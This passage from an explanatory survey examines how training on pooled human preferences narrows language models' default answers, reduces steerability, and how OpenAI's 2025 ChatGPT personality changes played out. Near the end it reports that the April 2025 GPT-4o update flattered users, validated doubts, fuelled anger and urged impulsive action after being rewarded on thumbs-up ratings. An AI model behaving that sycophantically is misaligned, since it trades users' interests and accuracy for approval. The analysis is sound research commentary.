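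GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude from the same formula that narrow output is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, so more computing power or better data would only bring the model closer to it. With a penalty weight they describe as common (equivalent to β = 1,000), a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, a popular suggestion for preserving variety, doesn't reliably help. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. Both arguments are about the optimum, and a real training run may stop well short of it, so the formula can't show how narrow any particular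 assistant is.

### Training that keeps the split

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) try to make a model's outputs match the split in raters' preferences, so that if 60% of raters want long answers, 60% of answers are long. They call the extreme case, in which a model virtually ignores a minority preference, *preference collapse*. They show that it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, because the base model's bias remains in the result. If the base model writes long answers 1% of the time and 60% of raters prefer them, training at β = 1 raises that only to 1.5%, so here the model neglects the majority's preference.

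They found such lopsided odds in pairs of answers sampled from two small models. Length may be one reason. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a particular 400-word answer is usually far less likely than a particular 100-word one. A model can still write 400 words half the time because there are vastly more texts of that length. The worked example above avoids this complication because it treats the two lengths as categories.

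Their remedy, *preference matching*, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, measured by entropy. The optimal probability of an answer is then e^reward / Z, which doesn't depend on the base model's probability, so a 60–40 vote produces a 60–40 mix of answers. The first version failed on real text. The larger of the two models, Llama-2-7B, got somewhat worse, and the smaller one, OPT-1.3B, wrote gibberish, because most possible strings of tokens are nonsense and the reward model doesn't score nonsense reliably. A second version applies the bonus only to answers that the base model finds plausible. It brought the models' preferences 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's, by the researchers' own measure, but made the answers somewhat less fluent. It also changed the default length of answers, which averaged 254 tokens in the setting the researchers highlight for Llama-2-7B,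 compared with 108 under standard RLHF.

Other methods change different parts of the objective. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) splits the KL penalty into two components, one for staying close to the base model and one for variety, so that developers can weight them separately. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards so that every answer above a quality threshold is equally likely at the optimum. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which the developer specifies the mix of stances directly.

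An assistant that varies its answers in proportion to users' preferences can satisfy fewer people than one that always gives the most popular answer. If 60% of users want long answers and the assistant always writes them, 60% get what they want. If it writes long answers 60% of the time at random, users who want a long answer get one 60% of the time, and users who want a short answer get one 40% of the time, so only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of answers are the right length. To do better, the assistant needs to know which length each user wants. Variety is useful when someone asks for ten story ideas, or when many people would otherwise all read the same opinion.

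### How much users can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage from pooling as *distortion*, the highest average value any policy could give users divided by the average value the trained policy gives them. A distortion of 2 means users get, on average, half the value they could have. They assume each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers by a personal Bradley–Terry formula. A number *s* (β in their paper, unrelated to the β above) sets how reliably people pick the answer they value more. At *s* = 5, people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, but when the values differ by only 0.1, they pick the answer they value more 62% of the time.

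Suppose 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value it at 0 and the others at 0.1. With *s* = 5, the special answer wins 0.2 × 99.3% + 0.8 × 37.8%, or almost exactly 50%, of its comparisons. It therefore appears tied with the others, although its average value is 0.20 and each of theirs is only 0.08. If there are many candidates and each person makes one comparison, no method can find the special answer except by luck.

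This kind of example shows that when each user contributes one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least (*s*/2) × (1 + e^−s)/(1 − e^−s), which is about 2.5 at *s* = 5 and close to *s*/2 when *s* is large. Standard RLHF does worse. Without a KL limit, its worst case is roughly between *s* and *s*² for large *s*, and with a KL limit it can grow exponentially. In Gölz and colleagues' analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF. The exponential example depends on raters comparing almost everything with an answer that the base model hardly ever writes, which makes the scores inaccurate for the answers it does write. In practice, developers often take comparison answers from the base model, and the analysis does not establish how bad RLHF can be in that case.

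*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best possible worst case. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average in direct comparisons, rather than giving each answer a score. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend it because it follows majority preferences, and with the five raters above it would choose the short answer. It still doesn't serve both sides when raters disagree over two answers. With a 60–40 split in favor of long answers and no KL limit, it writes long answers every time.

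### If the reward model sees the context

All of this assumes that the reward model has no information about the user. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, examine the case where it does. In their simplest example, half of users value one answer at 1 and the other at 0, and the rest have the opposite values. Any policy that treats everyone alike gives an average value of 0.5. If the context reveals which group a user belongs to, a policy can give each user the answer they prefer, for an average of 1.

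They also designed a training method for groups that overlap, such as beginners and people using a phone. It guarantees every group the same distortion limit that Nash learning guarantees for the whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer and the KL limit permits it, the group's distortion approaches 1, meaning almost no loss. If the context doesn't help predict preferences, the Nash learning limit still applies. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Both are far from the theoretical worst case, though people may disagree less about coffee than about politics. The developer has to choose the groups in advance, and small groups need more data. For the same total number of comparisons, a group a quarter of the size has roughly twice the error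 bound.

When the model has context, training still amplifies majority preferences, but the majority is among users who share that context. Among users who have written "in detail, please", perhaps 95% prefer the longer answer, and a developer would want them to get it nearly every time. If users who have said nothing about length prefer long answers 60–40, they still get them 98% of the time at β = 10. Those users get the default, so the results on Borda count, amplification and distortion still apply to it. Weak signals are also risky, because if the context predicts a preference with only 60% accuracy, a model trained at β = 10 will act as if the prediction were almost certain.

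### Concentration on purpose

An assistant should give some answers almost all the time. Dierking and colleagues describe narrowing as the intended effect of post-training, which should make good behaviour reliable and bad behaviour rare. Suppose 90% of raters prefer an answer with the correct date to one with a wrong date. A model that matched this split would give the wrong date 10% of the time. A model trained at β = 10, from a base model equally likely to give either answer, would give the wrong date about once in 3.5 billion answers. Xiao and colleagues therefore want preference matching only where an answer depends on opinion or taste.

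The reward gap doesn't show why raters disagreed. If 40% of raters mistakenly preferred a false answer, the gap would be ln 1.5, the same as for a 60–40 split over length. Training would therefore suppress the less popular answer equally strongly in both cases. Separate ratings of whether each answer is acceptable would help distinguish the two cases.

For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected such ratings from 20 people in Malaysia. Three participants judged each of three answers to 107 prompts, mostly about local or value-laden matters, and could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers each had the support of two or more judges. Training towards a single winner would discard the others. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and independent judgments at that rate would produce about the same result, so the 79% is less striking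 than it looks. It is still evidence that an answer can lose a comparison without being bad. With ratings like these, a developer could train strongly against answers that most people reject and leave the relative frequencies of the rest unchanged.

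## Whether training on pooled feedback narrows a model

In theory, training on pooled feedback can turn a 60–40 preference into a default that almost always matches the majority's choice. Studies of real models do find narrowing, but they use words like "variance" and "diversity" to mean at least three different things.

*Variety* is how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same prompt repeatedly, such as the bread-dough question asked fifty times. The *mix of perspectives* in its default answers is how those answers divide between the sides across a few hundred questions on which people disagree. *Default collapse* means that this mix has concentrated on one style or perspective. To test in-context steerability, someone can add "in fifty words" or "from the other side's point of view" to a prompt and see whether the answers change.

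A model can lose any of these and keep the others. For answer length, a standard identity separates variety from steerability:

total variance = average variance within each context + variance of the average length between contexts

Suppose half of users ask for a short answer and half for a long one. One assistant writes about 100 words for the first group and 400 for the second, with a standard deviation of 20 words in each case, so its total variance is 20² + 150² = 22,900. Another assistant ignores the requests and writes 100 or 400 words at random, so its total variance is 22,500, none of which comes from the requests. The two sets of answers are about equally varied, but the first assistant gives everyone roughly what they asked for and the second does so half the time. If training made the second assistant write 250 words every time, its variance would fall to zero without making it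 any less steerable.

The mix of perspectives in a model's answers is also distinct from how much those answers vary. A model could write fifty differently worded essays that all favour individual choice over loyalty to the group. A model could also give the same answer every time it is asked a given question and still have a balanced mix, if half of its answers across questions favour the individual and half favour the group.

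### Repeated answers to the same prompt

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites an early finding by Robert Kirk and colleagues from 2024 that RLHF made answers more alike, both for the same input and across different inputs. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) later examined whether current assistants repeat themselves. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real chats, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between embeddings on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The average similarity was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request, while answers to unrelated requests scored between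 0.1 and 0.2.

Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models from Alibaba both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Comparing answers to unrelated requests sets a low bar, though, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas have nothing in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used the original answers of 43 models to compare pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a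 sampling method meant to increase variety. Some repetition remains, but much less than the contrast between 0.8 and 0.1 suggests. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the unrelated pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

The ideas behind the metaphors are easier to interpret than the similarity scores. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to, 90% of the original answers used a river. That share is high, but a river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and nobody has measured how often people would choose it. The researchers ran a small pilot to find out, but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the supposedly human submissions.

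They also found that a model with a narrow default can still produce alternatives. In a newer set of 15 models, they told each model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Across twelve topics, this nearly tripled a measure of how many directions the embeddings spread in. The most common idea's share of the answers that the labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, so part of the gain may be in wording rather than ideas.

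Neither study compares models before and after training, so neither can show that pooled feedback caused the repetition. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open but identify one way reward models could contribute. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores tracked the average rating less closely among answers of similar quality. If a reward model gives different scores to two equally popular answers, training can amplify a difference where people have no preference. Some of the drop is expected, though, because almost any correlation weakens when the items compared differ less.

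Karouzos and colleagues made the before-and-after comparison with Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from each of 13 versions, on 15 kinds of task. The table shows how much the variety of meaning in the answers changed after each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Training route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
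|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons at length before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average of six versions) | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The largest losses came from supervised fine-tuning, which involves no comparisons between answers. The Think version learned from examples written by only two other models, and the Instruct version from a broader collection. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the narrowed Think model and recovered about 40% of what that model had lost. DPO is the only stage in the table that uses preference pairs, and it removed 4 points in one case and 23 in the other. A GPT model judged some of the pairs in the second case, so the 23 points don't isolate the effect of pooled human feedback.

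Several results in the same study show little or no loss. RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety, although its versions solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, against 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Variety of wording stayed stable or rose even where variety of meaning fell. In Think's stories, a measure of lexical variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An automated judge still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

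Some of the lost variety was also worth losing, since a model that makes fewer mistakes gives less varied answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, they estimated that 83% of the narrowing remained on a test of following formatting instructions and 57% to 64% on maths, but only 38% on one programming benchmark and under 10% on another. They also cite Shypula and colleagues (2025), who found that preference-tuned models were more varied than others when only high-quality outputs were counted.

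These measures all assess meaning or wording. A model could give fifty similar explanations of gluten at fifty different lengths, so the results don't show whether training narrowed the range of lengths.

### The mix of approaches in default answers

On questions from PRISM, many of which concern contested topics, Think's answers had 78% less variety of meaning than the base model's. Its repeated answers still contradicted one another fairly often, and more often than Instruct's, according to an automated test of logical consistency. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions were real differences of stance or incoherence. Someone has to label the perspectives in a model's answers to learn which ones it gives by default.

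*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compares human replies to 1,280 situations from Reddit with personal advice from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It sorts the replies into five approaches, or personas. A Healer comforts and a Stoic challenges, and both help the person see the situation clearly and decide for themselves. An Enabler comforts without helping in this way, a Doomer criticises without offering a way forward, and a Technician gives neutral, practical instructions.

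Depending on the model, 91.3% to 99.8% of replies used the Healer persona, compared with 46.2% of human replies. The *effective number* of personas, which is e raised to the entropy of their shares, was between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models and 3.87 for people. Equal use of all five personas would give 5, and a 90–10 split between two would give 1.38. Using other automated judges changed the size of the gap but not its direction.

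A high effective number isn't good in itself. An adviser who picked approaches at random would score 5 but give bad advice, because the right approach depends on whether the person is in crisis, in denial or just needs to know which form to fill in. The measure therefore doesn't separate the mix of approaches from adaptation to the situation. Kumar and colleagues could separate the two in Olmo 3 by also checking whether each reply took the same approach as the human reply to that situation. Agreement was barely above chance throughout training.

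The Healer share in Olmo 3 was 27% in the base model, 70% after supervised fine-tuning, 78% after DPO and 74% at the end. Again, most of the shift came before any training on preferences. Ratings from all three automated judges showed this shift toward reassurance, but only one judge's ratings showed the model using fewer approaches. The evidence that post-training made Olmo more reassuring is therefore better than the evidence that it made the advice less varied. A model can replace its most common approach with another without its advice becoming less varied.

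Training on the human replies easily restored the human mix but made the advice worse. It raised the effective number from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, compared with 4.08 for the people themselves. But when the human had been a Stoic, 57% to 68% of the imitations were Doomers. A group of 178 experienced advice-givers ranked each imitation model above the original only about a quarter of the time, even when they judged what would help in the long run. A better method used the human replies to choose the approach and had the model write its own advice, with further training for quality. Raters in a second study expected that model to help more in the long term than the original, but also saw more potential for harm.

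### Training toward one side

Dierking and colleagues tested whether training that narrows the default also reduces steerability. They used 2,953 multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers from opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions. For example, one question about tolerance for uncertainty asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The other five dimensions are deference to authority, the individual versus the group, competition versus care, long-term versus short-term goals, and indulgence versus restraint.

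For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each end, for twelve runs per model and method. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama-3.1. They kept all questions about work and family, and a third of the questions on other topics, out of the training and tested the models on these.

A default prompt contained only the question and its two options. A steering prompt also described one side as a principle, such as putting personal choice first, and told the model to follow it even against its usual recommendation. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction toward each side in turn. These are the average results for Llama-3.1:

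| Share of held-out questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model takes the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Model follows either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Model recognises which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The default starts at 50% because the average covers training toward both ends. The effects were about as strong on two new topics, work and family, as on the topics the model had trained on, so the model hadn't just memorised particular questions.

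The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. An automated judge scored these answers on a seven-point scale, where 7 meant full agreement with the requested side and 4 meant neutral. When Llama-3.1 was told to argue against its training, its average score fell from about 6.3 to 5.1, which was still on the requested side. Its default moved from 4.0 to 6.1 toward the trained side. A model that almost never picks the opposing option in a multiple-choice test may therefore still be able to argue for it. The seven-point scores are probably the better guide for an assistant that writes prose.

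The DPO runs show most clearly that a model with a narrow default can still be steerable. GPT-4.1 mini's default was almost entirely on the trained side at every strength of training. But its steerability, meaning how well it followed instructions to depart from that default, was above 80% at the weakest setting (β = 0.5) and below 25% at the strongest (β = 20).

Under RLHF, the trained side's share of default answers rose from 52% to 92% as training pressure increased from β = 5 to β = 1,000. Multiple-choice steerability declined at every setting, and faster at higher β. In free-form answers, steerability fell with longer training but not with higher β, and some of the weakest settings ended with the worst scores.

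Another reason for caution is that the researchers ran each configuration only once, so the results don't show how much they would vary by chance. Many of the RLHF models also gave most of their probability to something other than the two answer letters. At β = 10, the letters together received only 13% of the probability, so the multiple-choice score depends on which of two unlikely answers was more likely.

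### "Can't" and "won't"

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which answer the instruction calls for, or because it can tell but still gives the other one. Dierking and colleagues separated these explanations by showing the model a description of one side and asking which answer matched it. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognize the matching answer. A smaller group of questions fit the second explanation.

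The recognition training in the table's last column is the extra training described earlier, in which Llama-3.1 learned only to pick the answer that matched a described view. It restored both abilities, but how well it preserved the default varied across the twelve runs. In ten of them the model still took the trained side on at least 92% of questions, but in one, on long-term against short-term goals, it did so on only 35%. Free-form steerability also recovered to slightly above its original level among the answers that the judge accepted as valid, though in one run only 21% of answers were valid.

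The two abilities recovered together, which suggests that they're linked but doesn't prove that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability. A smaller experiment in the same study makes this simple explanation less likely. The researchers trained Llama-3.1 toward the majority views of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans on survey questions. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Both abilities started out poor, so they had less room to fall, but the result shows that recognition doesn't always fall before steerability does.

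Kumar and colleagues found that a model giving advice had information about when to challenge someone, but that this information had too little effect on its replies. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the model's internal activity as it read a situation. The probes identified the suitable approach more accurately than the model's replies reflected it. This doesn't contradict the recognition results, since a probe measures whether information is present, not whether the model can use it to answer a recognition question.

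### When the labels disagree

Dierking and colleagues used unanimous labels in most of their runs, but in some RLHF runs they reversed the label on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions to imitate conflicting feedback from populations split 75–25 and 55–45. The table gives the share of held-out questions on which the trained model took the majority's side by default at the strongest setting, β = 1,000.

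| Labels favouring the majority's side | Model takes that side by default |
|---|---|
| 100% | 92% |
| 75% | 93% |
| 55% | 70% |

A quarter of the labels disagreed with the rest, but this made no visible difference. At the weakest training setting, β = 5, all three figures were between 47% and 58%, so the disagreement mattered less than the training strength.

The reward models explain most of this. Those trained on 75–25 data scored the majority's answer higher on nearly every question, including new ones, because they had learned a general rule and treated the exceptions as noise. With 55–45 data, they learned the rule only weakly. The published figures imply that, averaged over the twelve reward models, the majority's answer scored higher on about two-thirds of held-out questions, close to the 70% in the table.

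The dissent in this experiment was random, though. Each question had one label, and nothing in the question indicated whether the researchers had reversed it, so the best the model could do was ignore the minority labels. Real disagreement often depends on context that a model could learn from.

### Setting the mix directly

Training less hard would reduce default collapse, but it would also weaken the good effects of training. The alternative that Dierking and colleagues propose, *stance-distribution matching*, adds a penalty when the default mix of perspectives departs from the developer's target. Reward still decides which answers the model prefers within each perspective. In theory, the best solution has a simple form:

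share of a perspective ∝ (its share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − α) × (its target share)^α, with α = β / (β + η)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and a smaller η means a stronger penalty for missing the target. Suppose raters favour the individual over the group by 60–40 on some question, and the base model is evenly split. Ordinary RLHF at β = 10 produces the majority's view 98% of the time. With an even target and η = 1, the model produces that view 59% of the time, and never more than 60% however large β becomes. With the same target and η = 10, it does so 88% of the time, approaching 98% as β grows. The method therefore guarantees that a perspective included in the target won't disappear as training gets stronger, but not that its share will be large.

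One language model decides which prompts involve the chosen dimension and rates each answer's position on a seven-point scale. Training then gives extra reward to answers whose position has been rarer in recent output than its target share. The system measures this mix across all relevant prompts, not across repeated answers to each one. A model could therefore meet an even target by always favouring the individual on some questions and the group on others, without varying its position on any single question.

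The evidence so far comes from two preliminary runs on an eight-billion-parameter model. In both, the method moved the default toward the rewarded side of one dimension and brought the mix on a second dimension closer to its target. The researchers leave the question of whether it preserves steerability to future work. They suggest that the two goals may conflict less when the reward concerns something separate from the perspectives, such as conciseness. A developer could then reward shorter answers and use the method to keep political opinions balanced. The method would be less useful for length itself, since a fixed mix of long and short answers doesn't give each person the length they want.

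### Training on differences between people

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) aim to train a model from the start to expect that different people and situations call for different answers. They gathered over 90 tasks from more than 40 sources, including surveys, ratings of chatbots, poems and random numbers. Each training example describes a task and then lists, in random order, several outputs from the same source, such as one person's answers to a series of survey questions.

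The model learns to predict each answer, but not the description or the questions. When predicting the first answer, it has only the description of the person, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything such a person might say. For later answers, it can use the earlier ones to infer what this particular person is like. The researchers leave out the description in a fifth of the examples so that the model also learns to rely on the answers alone. Training makes one pass through the data and uses no reward model.

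The researchers compared three versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama-3.1: the base model, the developer's own instruction-tuned model, and the base model after Spectrum Tuning. Their steerability tests mostly supply examples of what someone has said or chosen, whereas Dierking and colleagues gave an explicit instruction. On these tests, the instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate than the base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, they were significantly better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2. The instruction-tuned models could therefore still learn from examples in general, but were worse at using them to override what they would otherwise predict.

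Much of that weakness is overconfidence. When Gemma predicted one person's answers to the World Values Survey from that person's other answers, the base version was right 42.1% of the time, the instruction-tuned version 40.4% and the spectrum-tuned version 42.6%. The average gap between the probability the model gave its answers and how often they were right varied much more, from 1.5 percentage points for the base version to 22.3 for the instruction-tuned version and 0.6 for the spectrum-tuned version. An overconfident model may be right nearly as often as a well-calibrated one and still be worse at judging when to ask users what they want.

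Sorensen and colleagues also measured useful variety, by counting how many different valid answers a model gave in 100 attempts at tasks with many correct answers. The averages for the three families depend on the prompt:

| Distinct valid answers in 100 attempts | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

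When the prompt only described the task, the instruction-tuned models gave more distinct valid answers than the base models, because most of the base models' answers were invalid. When the prompt included examples, the base models gave twice as many. Whether ordinary post-training reduces useful variety therefore depends partly on whether the prompt includes examples, and most users of an assistant don't supply them.

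Tests on seven datasets, including international opinion surveys, measured how closely models match the mix of answers in a population. The instruction-tuned model was further from the true mix than its base model in 20 of 21 comparisons. Spectrum Tuning did better than the base model in 10, about equally well in 10, and worse in 1.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of pooled feedback, because the released models went through several kinds of training. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning were good at inferring what a person is like from examples, but on open-ended chat requests they often ignored plain length instructions such as "In five words". Steerability therefore involves more than one ability.

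### A direct test with complaints about length

None of these studies trains a model on opposing complaints about length. They use one-sided labels, randomly reversed labels, preference pairs for general quality, or finished models with a mixed training history. Results for length might differ for three reasons. Complaints in opposite directions partly cancel, unlike unanimous labels. It's also easier to tell which of two answers is shorter than which is more "collectivist", so recognition may be less fragile. And ordinary post-training made InstructGPT better than GPT-3 at following explicit length limits, even though it pooled contractors' judgements.

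Unlike in the value experiments, a developer training on a complaint log can choose whether to include the complaint in the prompt. Omitting it trains the model's default behavior, while including it trains how the model responds to such requests. The same log could therefore harm or improve steerability, depending on that choice.

An experiment to settle the matter would start from one model and train separate copies on equal amounts of data:

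| Training data | Is the complaint in the prompt? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Half "shorter", half "longer" | No | Effect of evenly split feedback |
| 40% "shorter", 60% "longer" | No | Effect of a small majority |
| All "shorter", or all "longer" | No | Effect of one-sided training |
| Half "shorter", half "longer" | Yes | Effect of training on the requests themselves |
| Comparisons between answers of equal length | No | Effect of additional training alone |

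The complaints should come from real users, with a record of who made each one, and the test questions should cover topics left out of the training. Researchers would train each copy several times at several values of β. To measure variety, they would draw fifty answers to each bare question and compare their length and meaning. To measure the default mix, they would record how often answers to different questions are short, medium or long. To measure steerability, they would ask for 50, 250 and 500 words and record how far each answer missed, then repeat the test with indirect cues such as "I'm reading this on my phone". A thousand requests per copy would be enough to detect a drop in compliance from 90% to 85%, a difference of over three standard errors, provided that repeated training runs differ by less than this drop.

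If steerability fell after training on evenly split complaints but not after the equal-length comparisons, pooling conflicting feedback would itself be harmful. If it fell only after one-sided training, the harm would come from pushing the default hard in one direction, and a developer with divided users would have less to worry about. If the default moved but steerability stayed the same, some users who don't ask for a length would still be disappointed, but anyone who asked for a different length could get it. The copies trained with the complaint in the prompt would show whether the same feedback can make the model better at giving each user the length they ask for while the default stays at 250 words.

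## What happened when ChatGPT's default personality was changed

OpenAI often changes ChatGPT's default tone for hundreds of millions of people at once, partly in response to their feedback. These changes reach far more people than any laboratory study, but they are much less controlled. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, started using more emoji in January 2025, and the company asked users what they thought. After an update in March, the model used fewer. On 25 April OpenAI announced another update, with "subtle changes to the way it responds", which the company had withdrawn by 29 April.

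### The April 2025 update

The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report a test isolating the effect of the ratings.

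A hypothetical example shows how changing the weights could have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply two points higher. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the candid reply leads by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points. If its weight rises to 40% and nobody's opinion changes, the flattering reply leads by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points. With β = 10, a model that initially chose each reply half the time would then choose the flattering one 88% of the time.

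Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did a small A/B test, which compared the ratings, side-by-side choices and usage of people who got the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The company released the update because the user data was positive, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

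The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it counted thumbs-ups, which the training had also rewarded. A model trained this way should do well on the test whether or not its users are better off.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. It has since committed to testing for sycophancy before a release and to treating personality problems as grounds for blocking it, even when the A/B test results are good.

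### A bad signal and a real disagreement

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also pointed out that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". The company promised more personalisation, including a choice of several default personalities. Both points are reasonable, but personalisation addresses only the limits of a single default, not the focus on short-term feedback.

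If people share bad business plans and give a thumbs-up to answers that praise them, a model trained on those ratings learns to praise bad plans. Training a separate model on each person's ratings doesn't fix this, because the developer is still treating a momentary reaction as a measure of what helps the user. More information about the user might even make the problem worse. OpenAI found that memory sometimes increased sycophancy, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

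Disagreement over tone is a different problem, and it may persist after months of use. One person likes a chatty assistant that uses emoji, and another wants plain facts. As with length, even a perfect measure of satisfaction would not produce a default that suits both. To tell the two problems apart, a developer could ask the same people about the same answers some weeks later. If they regret what they rated highly, the ratings were a bad signal, but if they stand by their ratings and still disagree, the developer has a reason to adapt the assistant to each of them.

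### The launch of GPT-5

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for all logged-in users and removed GPT-4o from the list of models they could choose. Many users disliked the replacement. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) reports complaints that its answers were shorter and less engaging, even to simple questions, so the dispute was about length as well as tone. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

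Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities. According to Northeast Herald's *Sam Altman addresses GPT-5 backlash, assures warmer tone* (2025), he said users had "very different opinions" about which model was better. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Promises a ‘Warmer’ GPT-5 After User Backlash* reports that some wanted humour and emoji and others wanted "cold logic". Altman planned to make GPT-5 warmer for everybody first, because customising it well for each user would "take longer".

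GPT-4o returned for paying users on 12 August, and three days later OpenAI made GPT-5's default personality warmer, adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question". OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* attribute the warmer personality to feedback that the model was "too reserved and professional". In a post reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI to rollout a friendlier ChatGPT-5 personality with subtle phrases* (2025), Altman wrote that the "real solution" was to let users customise ChatGPT's style much more.

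It is hard to say how much of the demand for warmth was demand for flattery. Futurism took the episode as a sign that many users were hooked on sycophancy and that OpenAI was giving in to them. OpenAI had anticipated this kind of worry, reporting that the warmer personality was no more sycophantic than the previous one on its internal tests. But it defined sycophancy there as excessive flattery that can feel insincere, which leaves out some of the worst behaviour from April, such as urging people to act on impulse.

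Like complaints about length, these complaints don't show what most users thought, and ten thousand upvotes represent a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. Besides the change in tone, users had lost a familiar model without warning, and some found GPT-5 slower or ran into tighter usage limits. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, connects the return of GPT-4o to the colder persona, but a GPT-5 with the old personality might have provoked some of the same anger.

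### Presets and tone controls

GPT-5 came with four optional personalities: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. Robot gave direct answers "without extra words". On 12 November 2025, with GPT-5.1, OpenAI renamed these and added Professional, Candid and Quirky, for a total of eight including the default. According to SD Times' *OpenAI's latest update delivers GPT-5.1 models and capabilities*, OpenAI said the options reflect how people "naturally steer the model". Simo, OpenAI's applications chief, gave the reason for them in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*: "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs".

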